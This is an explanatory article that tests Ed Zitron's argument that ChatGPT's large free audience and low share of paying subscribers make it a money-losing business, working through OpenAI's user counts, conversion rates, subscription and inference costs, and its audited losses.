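# Ed Zitron on ChatGPT's user numbers and paying subscribers

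## Zitron's argument and the business it describes

Ed Zitron is an English writer, podcaster and public relations executive who has become one of the best-known critics of the generative AI industry. Since 2024 he has argued that ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, has a huge audience but is a poor business, because few users pay and every user costs money to serve. He thinks such an audience does the company more harm than good. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, Search Engine Land reported.

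Zitron's newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, had more than 80,000 subscribers by January 2026, according to a Guardian profile excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. His weekly podcast, *Better Offline*, has reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows, according to a Wired profile cited in *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025). He is also the chief executive of EZPR, which a Scientific American author note described as a technology and business public relations agency. Longreads (2025) noted that his clients are mostly technology firms, some of them in AI. He came to the subject fairly late. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), he traced his interest to November 2023, when OpenAI briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff's devotion to Altman struck him as cult-like. He turned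 to the company's finances in mid-2024, after the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. He works mainly from press reports, leaked documents and outside estimates of web traffic.

### How ChatGPT earns money

Most people use ChatGPT's free tier, but OpenAI also sells three consumer subscriptions. Go costs $8 a month in the US and around $5 in countries such as India, according to reporting by The Information quoted by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%*. Plus costs $20 a month and Pro $200. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed a limited number of messages, uploads and images for free users, more of each for Go subscribers, and an advanced "reasoning" model, which does extra computing before it answers, only for Plus and above. By October 2026, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* listed unlimited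 everyday text chats for both Free and Go, so Go subscribers now pay mainly for higher limits on things like image generation, file uploads and data analysis.

OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to employers by the seat. In October 2024, the Teams plan cost $25 per user a month if billed yearly, or $30 if billed monthly. OpenAI did not publish a price for the larger Enterprise plan. Zitron's best evidence was a Reddit thread that suggested $60 a seat, with a minimum of 150 seats.

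Advertising is the newest source of income. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced US tests of ads on the free tier and on Go, and promised to keep Plus, Pro and the business plans ad-free. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, described the tests as part of a wider plan to raise revenue that also included e-commerce.

OpenAI's other main line of business is selling developers access to its models. A software firm connects its own product to a model through an API (application programming interface) and pays by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. In October 2024, GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and half as much for work that could wait up to a day. A ChatGPT subscription does not include API use.

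Because of this difference in pricing, heavier use brings OpenAI more revenue from the API but, before advertising, only adds to its costs from ChatGPT. An API customer who doubles its use of a model roughly doubles its bill. A Plus subscriber who sends twice as many messages still pays $20, and a free user still pays nothing, though OpenAI has to do about twice the computing in either case.

ChatGPT brought in most of OpenAI's revenue when Zitron began writing about it. His *OpenAI Is A Bad Business* (October 2024) started from a New York Times report that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue that year, $2.7 billion of it from ChatGPT. Ten million Plus subscribers at $20 a month would account for $2.4 billion of ChatGPT's revenue, leaving about $300 million for all the business seats. The mix has since shifted. In spring 2026, EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT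 Go*, citing CNBC, put enterprise customers at about 40% of OpenAI's business, with consumers making up the rest.

### Counting users and costs

A weekly active user is a person counted as having used a service at least once in a seven-day period. OpenAI prefers to publish this measure. Monthly active users are the same count over a month, so the monthly figure can't be smaller than the figure for any week within that month. The conversion rate is the number of paying subscribers divided by the number of active users. It is lower when calculated from monthly users than from weekly users, so a conversion rate means little unless the reader knows which count was used.

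Inference is the running of a finished model to produce an answer, and inference cost is the computing cost of answering users' requests. Training cost is the expense of building and updating the model, and it does not go up because one more person opens the app. Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more user or request.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 monthly users, 600 of whom use it in a typical week, and 30 subscribe at $20 a month. The conversion rate is 5% of weekly users or 3% of monthly users, and monthly revenue is $600. If a free user sends 40 requests a month, a subscriber sends 400, and each request costs one cent to answer, the marginal cost is 40 cents a month for a free user and $4 for a subscriber. Inference for all users costs $508 a month, which leaves $92 to put towards training, salaries and other expenses.

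### The four premises

The pieces of Zitron's argument are scattered across newsletters and interviews from October 2024 to May 2026. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. OpenAI's published user count is vague and flatters the company.
2. Only a few per cent of users pay, which suggests that the product is not very useful to most of them.
3. Each user, paying or not, costs OpenAI more than that user brings in.
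4. OpenAI cannot turn free users into money as Facebook and Google did.

Therefore a larger audience is a burden.

Zitron began questioning OpenAI's user count after he had made his other criticisms. In October 2024 he used the company's figure of 200 million weekly users without objecting to it. In *The Generative AI Con* (February 2025) he suspected that the number was too high, because the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb had found far fewer visitors to ChatGPT's website. A week later, in *There Is No AI Revolution*, he also had data on the mobile apps, acknowledged that he had lacked it before, and now believed that the monthly audience was well above the weekly figure OpenAI advertised. From then on he objected to the choice of measure, because OpenAI could pick the best seven days in a month. When he asked what counted as "active", the company pointed him to a tweet by its chief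 operating officer that gave no definition. He hypothesised that OpenAI published weekly users to stop people from working out what share of monthly users paid. In *How To Argue With An AI Booster* (August 2025) he added that an active user might be someone who had visited once in a week, and he began to question the paying counts too, because OpenAI was selling discounted university and trial seats.

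Low conversion, by contrast, was part of Zitron's argument from the start. He estimated that about 3% of monthly users paid in October 2024 and 2.583% in February 2025. In August 2025 he put the rate at 3.5% of weekly users and guessed that the monthly rate was below 3%. *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* (Zitron, 2026) gives his latest estimate, roughly 6% of weekly users, a rise he thought probably came from the cheap Go plan. He argues that people would gladly pay $20 a month for something that really simplified their lives and work, and he infers from these rates that ChatGPT doesn't. He attributes the size of its audience to publicity, since nearly every article about AI mentions ChatGPT and anyone curious can try it for free.

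His October 2024 piece gives a second, slightly different explanation. He wrote that the free version of ChatGPT was the main competitor to Plus, and that the free chatbots of Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were "effectively identical" to it. People might then find ChatGPT useful but decline to pay because the free product is good enough for them. Either explanation would hold subscription income down, so which one is right matters little for the conclusion about the business, but it matters a great deal for what can be inferred about the product from the conversion rate.

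Zitron's position on cost hardened over the first few months. In October 2024 he wrote that OpenAI lost money every time somebody used its product, but he "severely" doubted, rather than ruled out, that it made a profit on subscribers, and was certain only about the heaviest users. By February 2025 he was saying flatly that the company lost money on every paying customer. He based this partly on Altman's admission that the $200 Pro plan was losing money because subscribers used it more than expected. Both versions rest on the claim that ordinary software costs little to supply to one more customer, whereas each additional ChatGPT user needs more servers and more of the specialised chips that run the models, so growth does not lower the cost per user. In August 2025 he extended the argument to newer models, saying that reasoning had raised the cost of inference even where the price of a token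 had fallen.

Also in October 2024, Zitron contrasted OpenAI with Facebook and Google. He wrote that those companies had much lower infrastructure costs per user and could earn money immediately from people who paid nothing. They learned more about what a person might buy from every search or click, so frequent users were worth more to advertisers. ChatGPT had no advertising then, and he called its most frequent free users "a burden on a system that already burns money". At most, OpenAI could hope that a free user would one day subscribe.

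Once advertising became a real possibility, Zitron had to weaken this premise from the 2024 claim that OpenAI had no advertising income to a claim about how soon that income would come and how large it would be. When Bateman suggested to him in November 2025 that hundreds of millions of users were a substantial asset, Zitron pointed to the AI search company Perplexity, which by his account had made $20,000 from advertisements in 2024 and then shut the programme down. He argued that advertisers want to know where their material will appear and what will appear beside it, which is hard to guarantee when a model writes a fresh answer each time. They also tend to give new platforms small experimental budgets. He conceded that OpenAI might work it out eventually, perhaps given twenty years, but doubted that a company losing billions had that long.

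### Which premises the conclusion needs

A low conversion rate is not enough to show that a chatbot loses money. With 3% of its monthly users paying, the invented chatbot came out $92 ahead. If each request cost two cents and nothing else changed, inference would come to $1,016 against $600 of revenue, a loss of $416. If the service also earned 50 cents a month in advertising from each of its 970 free users, it would take in another $485 and be $69 ahead, with the conversion rate still at 3%.

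The same point holds generally. Write *c* for the conversion rate on monthly users, *p* for the subscription price, *k* for the monthly cost of serving a subscriber, *a* for advertising income per free user and *f* for the monthly cost of serving a free user. What the average user adds each month, before training and other overheads, is

*c* × (*p* − *k*) + (1 − *c*) × (*a* − *f*)

A larger audience is a burden if this sum is negative for the users whom growth brings in. A small *c* only gives the second half of the sum more weight. If free users bring in more advertising money than they cost, they are an asset even if nobody subscribes, which is roughly the position of Google's search engine. If they cost a few cents and bring in nothing, a small group of subscribers can cover their cost. Zitron more or less grants this. In October 2024 he wrote that converting 3% of free customers might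 ordinarily be on the low side of good for software, but that the problem was how much more generative AI costs to run.

The importance of the conversion rate depends on whether OpenAI loses money only on free users or on subscribers too. If only free users cost more than they bring in, the number of subscribers and the margin on each matter a great deal, and OpenAI could in principle fix the problem by persuading more people to pay. Since February 2025, however, Zitron has held that OpenAI loses money on subscribers as well. In that case, no conversion rate could make ChatGPT profitable without advertising, although turning a free user into a subscriber might reduce the loss. Consistent with this view, he predicted in April 2026, when writing about OpenAI's plan to add 109 million Go subscribers, that new subscribers at any price would probably increase the company's losses massively. But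 if subscribers also lose the company money, his conclusion no longer depends on the low conversion rate, which serves mainly as evidence about how useful people find ChatGPT.

Zitron's argument does not depend on the vagueness of the user count either, since a business can publish a poor statistic and still be sound. The vagueness matters because the other estimates use the count. If the true monthly audience is larger than the published weekly one, as Zitron believes, the conversion rate is worse than it looks, but the cost per user is lower, because the same computing bill is spread over more people. The bill per user is a third lower with 600 million users than with 400 million.

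Zitron's conclusion is about growth, so it also depends on how much serving users will cost in the future and how much income non-subscribers will bring in. A free user who loses OpenAI money this year could earn it money later if inference became cheap enough or advertisers paid enough. Zitron therefore has to show that neither will happen before OpenAI runs out of investors willing to cover its losses.

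## How many people use ChatGPT and how many pay

OpenAI announces ChatGPT's user count every few months but has seldom published a subscriber count with it. Before 2026, most subscriber figures came from The Information. Each row below pairs a user count with the subscriber count closest in date, and the two can be weeks apart.

| Date | Weekly users | Consumer subscribers | Business seats | Payers as a share of weekly users | Origin of the figures |
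|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 200 million | 10 million | 1 million | 5.5% (consumers alone 5.0%) | OpenAI for users, The Information for payers |
| Early 2025 | 400 million | 15.5 million, type of plan unclear | not separated | 3.9% | OpenAI for users, The Information for payers |
| August 2025, as Zitron had it | 700 million | 20 million | 5 million | 3.6% (consumers alone 2.9%) | OpenAI for users and seats, press reports for subscribers |
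| Summer 2025, as later reported | 700 million | 35 million | 5 million | 5.7% (consumers alone 5.0%) | OpenAI for users and seats, The Information for subscribers |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | 9 million | 6.6% (consumers alone 5.6%) | OpenAI |
| Late July 2026 | about 1 billion | no figure | no figure | unknown | The Information |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million, with business seats | not separated | 8.3% | OpenAI |

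The low rate for early 2025 may be partly due to the timing of the two figures. The Information reported the 15.5 million subscribers in January, before OpenAI announced 400 million users, and the number of users was growing fast.

Summer 2025 has two rows because Zitron's subscriber figure was too low. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the user count and the 5 million business seats in an interview that August, according to TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025). Zitron combined them with 20 million subscribers, a figure that appears to come from a press report that spring. In November, The Information reported that about 35 million people had been paying for Plus or Pro in July. Reuters could not verify the report, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025). The later figure raises the share of users who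 pay by more than half, though Zitron could not have known it in August.

OpenAI counted consumers and businesses separately in its announcement of 27 February 2026, according to Mr Branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026). The summer figures are less clear. In late July The Information reported that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. A few days later Friar wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company's models reached "more than one billion active users", but she gave no period for the count and did not limit it to ChatGPT. On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the weekly audience at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

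OpenAI gave the newest subscriber figure, more than 100 million, at a press briefing on 2 December. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) called this roughly double February's total, but noted that the new number includes business plans and the old one did not. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski, 2026) drew the same distinction. Adding February's 9 million business users to that month's 50 million consumer subscribers gives 59 million, so the paying base grew by about 70% in nine months while the weekly audience grew by a third.

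OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between consumers and businesses. If paying consumers were still 5.6% of weekly users, there would be about 67 million of them, leaving 33 million business seats, nearly four times as many as in February. That could have happened if OpenAI signed up many universities and very large employers, but it seems more likely that a larger share of consumers now pays.

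### Zitron's three calculations

In October 2024 Zitron calculated that about 3% of ChatGPT's monthly users paid for it, dividing 11 million paying subscribers (10 million on Plus and 1 million on business plans) by 350 million monthly users. The New York Times had reported that 350 million people used OpenAI's services each month as of June. Zitron noted that this figure might include people who reached the models through the API, which would mean that ChatGPT itself had fewer users and a higher conversion rate. But the monthly audience had probably grown between June and the autumn, which would make the rate lower.

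Later that month Friar gave a rate almost twice as high. She told Bloomberg TV that ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users and that 5% to 6% of free users signed up for the paid product, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Subscriptions Account for 75% of OpenAI’s Revenue*. Five to six per cent of 250 million is 12.5 million to 15 million people, not far above Zitron's 11 million. Most of the gap between the two rates therefore comes from dividing by 250 million weekly users instead of 350 million monthly users. Friar may also have meant the share of free users who upgrade at some point, which would be higher than the share paying at any one time because some subscribers cancel.

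Zitron's figure of 2.583%, from *There Is No AI Revolution* in February 2025, is 15.5 million subscribers divided by 600 million monthly users. He had no published monthly count, so he combined two outside estimates. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that 339 million people used the mobile app each month, and Similarweb estimated that the website had 246 million unique monthly visitors. Zitron acknowledged that an unknown number of people used both, and estimated the total at between 500 million and 600 million.

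He then used the top of that range without saying so. The app and website estimates add up to only 585 million, so 600 million leaves no room for people who used both. Outside estimates of this kind can miss users, and a true figure of 600 million isn't impossible, but the data aren't precise enough to justify three decimal places. The bottom of his range gives 3.1%, so "between 2.6% and 3.1%" would have been a fair statement of his result.

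In August 2025, in Where's Your Ed At, Zitron divided 25 million paying users by 700 million weekly users and got 3.5%. He then guessed that ChatGPT had 800 million or 900 million monthly users, which would put the monthly rate "lower than 3%". That is correct for 900 million users (2.8%) but not for 800 million (3.1%). His out-of-date subscriber count affects the result far more. With 35 million paying consumers and 5 million business seats, the monthly rate would have been 5.0% with 800 million users or 4.4% with 900 million.

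The share of monthly users who pay has probably risen since then too. *ChatGPT Has One Billion Users* (McIntyre, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that the ChatGPT app had a billion monthly users in May 2026. Dividing February's 59 million payers by that number gives 5.9%. Including people who use only the website would lower the rate. For instance, if ChatGPT had 1.2 billion monthly users in total, February's payers would be 4.9% of them. Including anyone who subscribed between February and May would raise the rate. Zitron's 3% was a reasonable estimate for 2024, but it is well below any plausible estimate for 2026.

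### Weekly, monthly or daily

In February 2025, Zitron corrected his user count by adding app data to web traffic, and he reversed his interpretation of it. A larger audience had seemed good for OpenAI, but he now took it as evidence that a smaller share of users paid and, because he believed every user lost the company money, that its costs were higher.

Zitron was right that OpenAI would not define an active user when he asked, but it has since published a definition for one set of data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a person as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. A single message is enough, so the threshold is nearly as low as Zitron feared, although opening the website doesn't count. The fixed dates also prevent the company from choosing its best week. But these data cover only adults on the free and individual paid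 plans, and OpenAI has not said that its headline figures, such as the 1.2 billion, follow the same rule. A month after this definition appeared, Friar used the term "active users" without specifying a period.

Choosing the best week could inflate the user figure in a single announcement, especially if use drops during school holidays, but it can't explain much of a rise from 200 million to 1.2 billion users in just over two years.

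Zitron also hypothesizes that OpenAI publishes weekly users to stop people from calculating the conversion rate, but there is less evidence for this. Friar volunteered a conversion rate in 2024. OpenAI also seems to use weekly figures for its own planning. The Information based its report about the billion-user target on data that the company had shared internally, and the projections it obtained in 2025 assumed that 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users would be paying by 2030. If OpenAI had adopted the measure purely for publicity, it would have less reason to set its own targets by it. A monthly count would also have given OpenAI a larger audience to boast about. OpenAI's executives may still like how the weekly rate looks, but Zitron has offered no direct evidence of the motive he suggests.

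The technology analyst Benedict Evans objects to weekly users for a different reason. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle* (2025), he argued that people would use a tool every day if it had really changed their lives, and that a weekly count combines daily users with people who try it now and then. Zitron wants a monthly count, but Evans wants a daily one, which would make the audience smaller and the conversion rate higher. Evans's objection relates more directly to usefulness, because a daily count would help separate habitual users from curious ones, whether or not they pay.

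### Who counts as a customer

Zitron also doubts that everyone counted as a paying user pays full price. In 2024 he noted that 100,000 of the million business seats belonged to the consultancy PwC, which had also agreed to resell the product, and he guessed that it got a discount. In August 2025 he cited California State University, which accounted for 500,000 of OpenAI's 5 million business customers under a $15 million deal. If the money covers one year, that comes to $2.50 per person per month, about a tenth of the list price of the Teams plan. He had also seen reports of $1 trials of Teams, and of Plus at $10 a month for people who tried to cancel, but said he did not know how widespread these offers were.

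The known discounts hardly change the conversion rate. Taking the Cal State seats out of Zitron's August 2025 total leaves 24.5 million payers, and the share of weekly users who pay stays at 3.5%. Removing every business seat lowers it to 2.9%. Discounts matter much more for revenue, because multiplying a customer count by the list price overstates it. At $25 a month, the half-million Cal State seats would bring in $150 million a year, ten times what Zitron says the university paid.

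Business seats also make it harder to judge the product by its conversion rate. An employer or university decides to buy them, and a student with a Cal State account may never have thought ChatGPT worth paying for. Consumer subscriptions are better evidence of what individuals want. The newest figure makes this problem harder to avoid, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the 100 million are consumers or, as Faisal noted, whether the total includes education accounts.

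### Do few payers mean little use?

Because ChatGPT users can choose the free version over the paid one, the small number of subscribers is not good evidence for Zitron's claim that the product has little use. Someone who gets $30 worth of help a month from the free version and would get $40 worth from Plus won't pay $20 for the extra $10 worth, even though she finds the free version very useful. The better the free version is, the more people like her there will be. Zitron's own remark that free ChatGPT is the main competitor to Plus fits this explanation better than it fits his claim.

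Where users live also affects how many pay. Friar said in August 2025 that 85% of weekly users were outside the US, and mentioned India, Indonesia, Brazil, Vietnam and the Philippines, according to TBPN Digest. Twenty dollars is a much larger share of a typical income in those countries. The remaining 15% comes to about 105 million weekly users in the US. If half of the 35 million subscribers that summer were American, an assumption made only for illustration, about 17% of American users were paying, compared with 3% elsewhere and 5% worldwide. OpenAI found that weekly use had grown fastest, relative to its July 2023 level, in countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, a UN measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Such growth lowers the average conversion rate even if nobody's opinion of the product changes.

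Zitron imagined that many people used ChatGPT infrequently at best, out of curiosity or for basic tasks. The available data suggest heavier use on average. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a working paper written partly by OpenAI staff, reported that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. But a small group of very heavy users could raise that average while a large group sent only one or two messages a week, so Zitron could still be right about many people.

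OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026 and compared each person's recent activity with their first 28 days. After six months, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, which is some evidence against the idea that people typically lose interest after a few weeks. The increase in messages is more informative, because the number of tasks a person has ever tried can only go up. But that increase is relative, so someone who went from two messages a week to three would fit it. OpenAI also left out people who sent nothing in the 28 days after signing up.

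This is in some tension with Zitron's use of Altman's remark about the Pro plan as evidence on costs. People who pay $200 a month for ChatGPT and use it more than OpenAI expected presumably get something from it. But they are a tiny and unusual group, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about people who have never paid.

Most of these objections don't apply to a narrower claim Zitron makes. He wrote in Where's Your Ed At that search and brainstorming, two common uses of ChatGPT, were not lasting business models because other companies offer much the same thing. On this view, a product can be useful and still be hard to sell. The conversion rate is decent evidence that ChatGPT is hard to sell, since it measures what people will pay for given the free alternatives, but it is poor evidence that they get little from using it.

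Low conversion is also common at other companies that offer a free version, as their published results for the end of 2024 show. Spotify is an exception, with 263 million subscribers out of 675 million monthly users, or 39%. The language-learning app Duolingo had 9.5 million paying subscribers out of about 117 million monthly users, or 8%. Dropbox, which stores files online, had 18 million paying users out of more than 700 million registered users, or at most 2.6%. Its rate would be higher as a share of monthly users, because registered users include people who opened an account years ago and never came back.

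About 3% of ChatGPT's monthly users paid in 2024, well below Duolingo's rate, so Zitron had some reason to call the figure weak. A rate near 5% in early 2026 would still be lower than Duolingo's, but no longer far below it. Spotify gives people a strong reason to upgrade, since its free version interrupts music with ads and limits what listeners can do on a phone. Dropbox was profitable in 2024 even though so few of its users paid, because storing a few files for a free account costs very little.

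## Whether each user loses money

Zitron says that ChatGPT's users, unlike Dropbox's, are expensive to serve, but he often doesn't distinguish between three claims: that OpenAI as a whole loses money, that it loses money on free users, and that it loses money on paying subscribers. OpenAI's accounts can show whether the company loses money. Testing the claim about free users requires knowing the cost of answering their requests and the advertising income they generate. Testing the claim about subscribers requires comparing what those on each plan pay with the cost of serving them, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

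The company certainly loses money. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published these figures from its audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
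| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

The net loss for 2025 was even larger, at $38.5 billion, mainly because the accounting value of investors' stakes changed, so the operating loss is a better guide to the business. Research and development, which includes training, explains most of the operating loss. Without that spending, OpenAI would still have lost about $1 billion in 2024 and $1.7 billion in 2025. This gives Zitron some support, because training isn't the only problem, but the loss without research and development fell from 26% of revenue to 13%.

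Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, although revenue grew by about half. The third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, which looks like the pattern Zitron describes, in which growth makes the losses bigger. But those costs include training the next models, and businesses now supply more than half of the revenue, so the totals don't show whether ChatGPT's users lose OpenAI money.

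### The 2024 figures

Zitron relied on press reports when he wrote in February 2025 that OpenAI lost money on every paying customer. The reports put OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $4 billion, with $3 billion from subscriptions and $1 billion from the API. They put its total spending at $9 billion, including $2 billion to run its models and $3 billion to train them. He concluded that running the software it sold cost OpenAI a billion dollars more than its entire revenue, before any other expense.

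He got that extra billion by adding training costs to running costs, for a total of $5 billion. Training costs the same whether or not one more person subscribes. Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, noticed that without training costs, his figures left a surplus of $2 billion. One of them added that OpenAI would have had $1.3 billion left after paying its $700 million in salaries.

Other commenters replied that running a service involves expenses besides computing. They pointed to a table from The Information that listed $700 million for Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and $400 million for hosting, both of which probably grow with the number of subscribers. Subtracting these leaves a surplus of $900 million. Salaries reduce it to $200 million, and marketing ($300 million) and administration ($600 million) turn it into a loss of $700 million. Zitron's figures can therefore produce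 a loss even without training costs, but only by counting expenses that mostly wouldn't change if one more customer signed up. The commenter who raised these extra costs still thought that an ordinary subscriber probably brought in more money than he or she added to them.

On these figures, subscriptions as a whole made money before fixed costs, which is a stronger conclusion than the commenters drew. Subscribers paid $3 billion. If they had used all $2 billion of the computing and all $400 million of the hosting, and Microsoft had taken 20% of their payments, the total cost would have been $3 billion, equal to what they paid. But free users and API customers must have used a good part of that computing, so subscribers cost less than that. One plan could still have lost money while the others made up for it.

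### Heavy users on a flat price

In January 2025, about a month after Pro launched, Altman said that unexpectedly heavy use was making the plan lose money. *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he had chosen the price himself and expected it to be profitable. OpenAI also set the $20 price of Plus without careful study, after testing $20 and $42 and finding that people thought $42 was a little too much. Altman's statement is good evidence about Pro in its first weeks, but he did not say that Plus lost money, and people who choose a $200 plan are probably those who expect to use ChatGPT most.

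SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, later tested how much use several subscriptions allow. It ran long coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, until it hit the weekly limits. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports that the top Pro plan allowed use worth $14,000 at API list prices, which are what OpenAI charges developers. Despite the headline, this is not an estimate of what OpenAI would spend.

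SemiAnalysis also calculated that OpenAI breaks even on the $200 top plan when a subscriber uses 5.7% of the allowance. The whole allowance would therefore cost OpenAI about $3,500, a quarter of the allowance's list price. For Plus the break-even point is 11.4%, so a fully used $20 subscription would cost OpenAI about $175. If Plus subscribers used 5% of their allowance on average, they would cost OpenAI less than $9 a month each, and at 20% they would cost $35. OpenAI has not disclosed average usage.

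Zitron has made a similar argument from individual cases. He found users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who could use $1,000 to $2,000 worth of it in a week on a $200 monthly plan, and he called ChatGPT subscriptions "deeply unprofitable". If he was counting at list prices and the real cost is a quarter of those prices, one such week would cost OpenAI $250 to $500, which is more than the monthly fee.

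The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* argued in response in April 2026 that such users don't show that the average subscriber is unprofitable. An all-you-can-eat restaurant probably loses money on its hungriest guests and makes it back on everyone else. In an invented example, 100 people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot. Ninety are light users who cost the company $5 each, and ten are heavy users who cost it $80 each. The company takes in $2,000, spends $1,250 and keeps $750, even though it loses $60 on every heavy user.

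With 20 heavy users instead of ten, the company would only break even, and with 30 it would lose $750. If it limited use so that each heavy user cost at most $50, it would make $150 even with 30 of them, provided that they didn't cancel.

The Argument is right that Zitron can't conclude from a few expensive users that the whole business loses money. But the restaurant comparison is somewhat generous to OpenAI, because a guest can only eat so much, whereas a subscriber can leave an agent working overnight. TechSpot reported that agentic systems can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt. If more subscribers use ChatGPT this way, last year's average will be a poor guide to next year's. Whether OpenAI then loses money depends largely on how strictly it limits use, and its limits so far have allowed far more use than the price covers.

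### What OpenAI spends on inference

The LessWrong objection relied on OpenAI having spent only $2 billion running its models in 2024. In November 2025, Zitron reported from leaked documents in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* that the company spent $3.76 billion on inference at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 figure is slightly more than OpenAI's audited revenue for that year. If all of that spending went on serving customers and free users, the surplus the commenters found did not exist.

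The audited accounts that Zitron published seven months later make this reading doubtful. In 2025, OpenAI recorded $6.05 billion of charges from Microsoft under cost of revenue and $0.53 billion under sales and marketing. The total of $6.6 billion for twelve months is well below the $8.67 billion of inference in the Azure figures for nine months. Unless the two sets of documents count things differently, about $2 billion or more of that inference must be in the $10.59 billion of Microsoft charges that OpenAI recorded as research and development. This is plausible, because AI companies also run their models for research, for instance to produce training data. The Azure figures are probably a fair measure of OpenAI's total spending on running models, but they overstate the cost of serving users.

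Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to estimate that cost directly in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). The estimate covers all of OpenAI's sales from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion, and computing for all users, including free ones, cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that margin, and after Microsoft took its share of revenue, OpenAI probably made a loss.

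Serving GPT-5 did not earn enough to cover the cost of developing it. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch and made about $2 billion in gross profit in the four months after it. Sevilla and colleagues offered this comparison as an illustration, because any rule for assigning research costs to one model is somewhat arbitrary and some of the work on GPT-5 will help its successors. However, they put OpenAI's research and development spending for all of 2025 at $15 billion, below the audited figure of $19.2 billion. The Argument summarised their finding as OpenAI making money on serving GPT-5 but not enough to cover its training. That summary is accurate if the cost of serving includes only computing, but too favourable if it also includes staff and Microsoft's share.

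Citing The Information, Sevilla and colleagues put spending on inference in 2025 at about $4.5 billion for paying customers and about $4 billion for free users. ChatGPT had no advertising that year, so paying customers covered the computing for both groups. Their own share took about 34% of the audited revenue of $13.07 billion, so Zitron's claim that OpenAI loses money on paying customers looks wrong for the group as a whole.

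These totals also give a rough upper limit on the computing cost of the average subscriber. The $4.5 billion includes the cost of serving API customers, but suppose that subscribers accounted for all of it and that OpenAI averaged only 30 million of them that year, which is probably too low. Each would have cost $12.50 a month. Microsoft's 20% would take another $4 of a Plus subscriber's $20, leaving $3.50. So Plus probably covered its own computing in 2025, contrary to what Zitron had been saying since February of that year. The calculation doesn't show the same for Go, which brings in $8 a month or less, and it can't rule out losses on Pro.

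### The cost of free users

Free users were a real expense. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from about 300 million to nearly 900 million over 2025, with roughly 570 million free users in an average week. At $4 billion in total, each cost about $7 for the year, or just under 60 cents a month. In the summer of 2025 there were 16 or 17 free users for every paying one, and together they cost about $10 a month, half the price of a $20 subscription. Here the low conversion rate does hurt OpenAI, and advertising would need to bring in about 60 cents a month per free user to cover the cost.

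This cost is hard to find in OpenAI's accounts. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that the company counts computing for free users as marketing, because its reported marketing costs jumped from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025. If so, the gross margin in the audited accounts, which rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, excludes the cost of serving free users. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that a different, "adjusted" gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in the same year that inference costs reached $8.4 billion. Both margins could be right if paying customers became more profitable to serve while the cost of serving free users grew faster than revenue.

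Only $527 million of OpenAI's marketing expenses in 2025 came from Microsoft, which counts against this explanation. If it were correct, OpenAI would have had to run most free users' requests on other suppliers' machines or record part of the cost elsewhere. Reports of the third-quarter 2026 results gave an operating loss but no gross margin, and they did not separate free use from paid use.

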